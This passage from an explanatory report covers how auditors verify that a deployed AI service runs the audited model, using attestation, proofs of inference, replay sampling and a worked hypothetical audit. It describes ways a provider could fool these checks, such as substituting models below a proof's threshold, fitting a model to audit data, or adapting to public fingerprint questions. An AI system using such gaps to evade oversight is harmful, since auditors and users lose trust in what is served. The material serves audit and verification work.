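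The proof the auditor needs also depends on how she examined the model. If she had the weights and configuration, she can compute C herself. If she tested the model only through an API, the provider could let her test one model and commit to another, so she needs proof that both her test answers and the answers users get later came from the model committed to in C.

### File signing and signed answers

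A developer can sign a weights file by signing its hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved exactly that file, so people who download open weights can detect altered copies.

A valid signature, like a matching hash, is not evidence of which file the servers load. It also does not show that the auditor examined the signed version, unless she recorded its hash.

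A provider could instead sign each answer along with a statement that the claimed model wrote it. Song objects that such a receipt comes from the party whose cheating the auditor wants to detect. A dishonest provider would sign as readily as an honest one, so the receipt has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The receipt does stop the provider from later denying that it sent the answer, which helps if other evidence shows that a substitute model wrote it.

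### Attestation

Attestation moves the signing key into hardware that the provider is not supposed to be able to tamper with. The details vary between products, but a typical design works like this:

1. The chip maker gives each processor a private key and certifies the matching public key.
2. As the server starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and updates a running measurement: m ← H(m, H(component)). Changing a component, or the order of the components, changes the final value.
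3. The measured software loads the weights and settings, hashes them and checks the result against C.
4. The software creates a response key and keeps its private half in protected memory.
5. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the public half of the response key and a random number from the auditor, which shows that the report is new.
6. The software signs each request and answer with the response key.

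The auditor checks the chip maker's certificate, the random number, the measurement and the signature on the answer. If all four are right, the answer came from the measured software. She still needs to know what that software does. A program could load the claimed model but forward every request to a cheaper one, and its measurement would still be genuine. Someone independent therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured program.

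Attestation, like *ExpProof*'s proofs, covers only the answers that come with it. Therefore, either users' software has to check the signatures, or the auditor has to collect answers from ordinary accounts and check them herself.

Ristea and Mavroudis note that attestation does not protect against a provider who controls the whole attestation infrastructure. Even when the chip maker is independent, the evidence is only as trustworthy as the maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through, for example, timing or power use), as Song points out. An auditor should therefore record the firmware version with each report, so that if a flaw is found later, she can tell which reports it affects.

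### The cost of protected hardware

Cai and colleagues measured an overhead of about 3% to 16%, depending on the load and the metric, for a model with only 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 processor. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that H100s processed 4% to 8% fewer tokens per second in protected mode, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports larger losses, 11.5% to 20.2%, when many requests ran at once. The larger of its two models, with 30 billion parameters, reached its capacity limit at a lower load in protected mode.

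The largest models run on several processors, and these processors must encrypt the data they exchange. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested Nvidia's newer B200 processors and measured a performance loss of 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. Both work at Confidential.ai, so independent confirmation would be useful. They attribute the loss to a fixed overhead for each operation on the host computer, which matters less in large batches, and to an overhead that grows with the share of time the processors spend exchanging encrypted data. The 1% to 3% figure may therefore not hold for a model spread over many more processors.

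Protected hardware can also help with the examination before launch. Google DeepMind (2026) described a "double-blind" evaluation that runs inside a protected processor, so evaluators don't have to show the developer their test questions. If the hardware also reports C during such an evaluation, the auditor can link her findings to C without holding the weights.

### How a proof of inference works

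A zero-knowledge proof of inference needs no trusted chip. The provider proves that

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the answer, F is the model's computation, W is the committed weights, x is the request and r is the random seed. Anyone who has the commitment, the request and the answer can check the proof, which reveals nothing else about the weights.

The verifier cannot repeat the whole computation, so she relies on random checks that a wrong result almost never passes. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the provider reports that their product D has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector v, such as (2, 3), and compares A(Bv) with Dv. Both equal (104, 236). If the provider had changed the 50 to 51, Dv would be (104, 239) and the check would fail.

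For large matrices, this check takes far less computation than multiplying A by B. The provider has to fix D before it learns v, since otherwise it could choose an error that v does not reveal. Proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind and derive the random values from a hash of what the provider has already committed to. They also use further commitments so that the verifier never sees the matrices.

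These systems usually compute with remainders after division by a large prime, so different numbers can be treated as equal. If the prime were 7, the numbers 3 and 10 would have the same remainder, and one could replace the other in a proof that checked only remainders. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, addresses this by also proving that both sides of every equation stay below the prime, which is about 2 billion.

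### What proofs cost

The first proofs for language models were far too slow for audits. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A 2024 system, zkLLM, took 986 seconds to make commitments and then 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version. At zkLLM's rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would need more than 18 days of proving and about 23 days of commitments.

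By November 2026, proofs of inference had become much faster to generate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. FlashProve, which Anthropic released that month with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, processes about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take about 9 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for the same number of tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

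| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (about 17 billion of 400 billion parameters used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B (all parameters used) |
| Speed on one processor | about 110 tokens per second | about 44 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |
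| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core | about 21 seconds | about 19 seconds |

The speeds are for different processors, and the cost ratios use different baselines, so the table does not show which system is more efficient. The two systems also prove different things. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one generated token, the most likely one after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and the point at which the reply stops. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model. Solberg intends Sable for open-weight models and for verifiers such as auditors.

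An auditor does not need a proof for every answer. If the provider first commits to all its answers and the auditor then picks one in 1,000 at random to be proved, proofs that take 72 times as much computing as ordinary use add about 7% to the provider's total.

### Proofs about a slightly different model

FlashProve and Sable both replace the model's usual arithmetic with integer arithmetic, because a proof needs a computation with exactly one right result. The integer model sometimes chooses a different token from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the ordinary 16-bit model on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text. If disagreements were independent and as common in answers as in that text, about 5% of 20-token answers would match in full.

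An honest provider that serves the ordinary model therefore often could not prove its own answers. To use these proofs, the provider has to serve the integer version, and the auditor has to examine it. The two versions may still be similar in quality. For two newer Qwen models, Solberg found that the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge exam and a set of mathematics problems.

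Song tries to avoid the problem by proving that the ordinary computation was done correctly, within limits for rounding error. The provider commits to a record of the computation, and the proof covers a random selection of its parts. The calculation is the same as for random checks under mixed routing. If half of the work is wrong, the probability that 105 checks all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁴¹. But the default settings guarantee nothing when less than half of the work or fewer than half of the tokens are wrong, so a provider could replace 49% of the tokens in every answer and stay below the threshold. Song argues that realistic substitutions affect nearly all of an answer, and an auditor can choose a stricter threshold, which takes more computation. The largest complete demonstrations are also small, and a proof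 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a faster method that provides less certainty. The provider commits to every intermediate value and reveals a few of them along random paths through the network. For Llama 2 7B, the paper reports 5.8 milliseconds for the commitment and 12.44 milliseconds for verification, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce its proof. The method assumes that different models produce sufficiently different intermediate values, which experiments have to support. It also reveals some of the weights.

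No major service yet offers such proofs for its answers. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

### Valid proofs with false assumptions

A mathematically correct proof can still support the wrong conclusion. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied schemes in which a provider proves that a secret model meets some standard, such as a level of accuracy, on an auditor's dataset. They showed that a model could have a valid certificate for over 99% accuracy on the audit data but be less than 30% accurate on fresh samples from the same source.

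The certificate was true of the audit data, but it was misleading because people would take it as evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Many of these schemes do nothing to ensure that the model behaves the same way outside the audit. Luck and colleagues define stricter security requirements and give a general protocol that provably meets them.

If the auditor draws her test cases after the provider has committed to the model, the provider cannot fit the model to them. A model that is right 30% of the time would answer all 20 fresh cases correctly about once in 29 billion attempts (0.3²⁰).

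In an identity audit, a proof that an answer came from C only shows that the findings about C apply to the model that gave the answer. If a finding is misleading because the provider prepared C for the examination, even a perfect proof that C is deployed will extend that finding to the system serving every user.

The proof software can be wrong. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol sound in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but Help Net Security reports that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The fast verifier agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, which is good evidence that the two are equivalent but does not guarantee it.

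### Choosing between hardware and replay

Researchers disagree about how much of this machinery an audit needs. Cai and colleagues favour protected hardware when a provider is determined to avoid detection, because the text-based tests they tried missed subtle model substitutions and a provider can adapt to such tests. They acknowledge that providers would have to adopt the hardware.

Karvonen and colleagues show that replay can be effective on ordinary hardware. Running a model costs a few dollars per million tokens. Because a systematic fault affects many answers, replaying a small random sample can give high confidence in the whole service. Song objects that replay needs the weights, the hidden prompt and the seed, and that customers of a closed service have none of these.

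The two positions are easier to reconcile when the verifier is an official auditor. An auditor may be able to get the weights, which a customer can't, and could then use replay to detect some faults that attestation misses. If the approved software contained a bug like Anthropic's in 2025, every attestation report and answer signature would still be valid, but replay on a correct copy would reveal the bug.

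Ristea and Mavroudis would use attestation for high-stakes regulatory decisions, where the provider may have a reason to conceal a change, and outside fingerprinting to look for unannounced changes between audits. They suggest splitting the fingerprinting questions into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that changes over time. If answers to the public questions stay the same while answers to the private ones change, the provider may have adapted to the public questions.

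That division seems right for closed models. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) also says that proving which model version is running appears achievable with current methods.

### An audit from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a developer lets an auditor examine a closed model in March, on a machine that neither of them can change alone. She hashes the weights, system prompt, filters, settings and software herself. Among other things, she finds that the service refuses 98% of a set of dangerous requests and that the model has not memorised a set of medical records.

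Before launch, she also runs the model on each type of processor the developer plans to use and measures how much honest answers differ. She sets her replay test so that 1% of honest answers fail. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on AI verification, recommends identifying typical false positives in this way. It also recommends that the two sides agree beforehand on how to disclose more and more information until they can tell whether a problem comes from technical error or malice.

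On 4 May the developer launches the service and publishes C, and the auditor confirms that it matches her own value. From then on, the developer publishes a daily commitment to a log of all requests and answers, and the auditor picks 300 requests a month at random to replay. To detect substituted answers left out of the log, she also collects answers through ordinary accounts and checks that each one appears there.

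She will investigate any month in which nine or more of the 300 answers fail. An honest service would reach nine failures in about 0.4% of months, and at least once in about 4% of years. If the developer sent 5% of requests to a substitute that always failed, she would notice in about 99% of months. At 1%, she would notice in only about 15% of months, but she would have about an 85% chance of noticing at least once in a year.

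In September, 14 answers fail. She looks for innocent causes in the order that is cheapest to check:

- She replays some answers from May to see whether her own copy or software has changed. They still match.
- She repeats the test on the type of processor that produced the failed answers. They still fail.
- She sorts the failures by date, region and subject. Eleven of them are about chemistry, and all eleven date from 9 September or later.

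The developer then discloses that a filter it updated on 9 September now sends some chemistry questions to an older model. Some services do this openly. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that when outside evaluators tested Claude Fable 5, the service refused some prompts or sent them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

The auditor checks the developer's account by replaying the eleven answers on a reference copy of the older model, and they match. She would expect the remaining three failures from an honest service. The evidence now favours a routing change over a hidden substitution, but the service still differs from the one she examined.

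She therefore tests refusals again with the new filter and both models. Her finding about medical records still applies to answers from the original weights, so she only has to repeat that test on the older model. The developer publishes a new commitment that covers both models, the filter and the routing rule. She backdates the end of the first certificate to 8 September, the day before the change, because users had been getting the altered service for some time before she noticed.

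### Records and the reference copy

Without good records, investigators may be unable to tell which system caused harm. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission and a group of US state attorneys general took action, but Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one later replaced it.

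An auditor should record:

- the commitment, the hash of each part, and the dates, regions and types of account it covers;
- the full request for each checked answer, including hidden prompts, with the answer, the seed and any signature, proof or attestation report;
- the software, processor type and firmware version used on each side;
- the thresholds and false alarm rates, with evidence that she set them before the checks;
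- every check, including the passes, and every change that the provider announced.

The provider should not be the only holder of the reference copy, because it could then update the copy and the service together and the two would still match. An auditor who holds the weights of a closed model can test it at any time, but she also becomes a target for thieves. It is safer for a third party to keep the copy encrypted on an isolated machine and to require keys from both the auditor and the developer to run it. The auditor keeps her own record of the copy's hash and checks the copy against it before every use.

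If the developer will not let the weights leave its premises, the auditor can keep recorded answers for fingerprinting. She then cannot replay new requests and has to rely on attestation or proofs for the link to C.

Whoever holds the copy also has to keep the software and a processor that can run it, for as long as anyone relies on the findings. Otherwise, nobody could rule out replacement equipment as the cause of a mismatch several years later.
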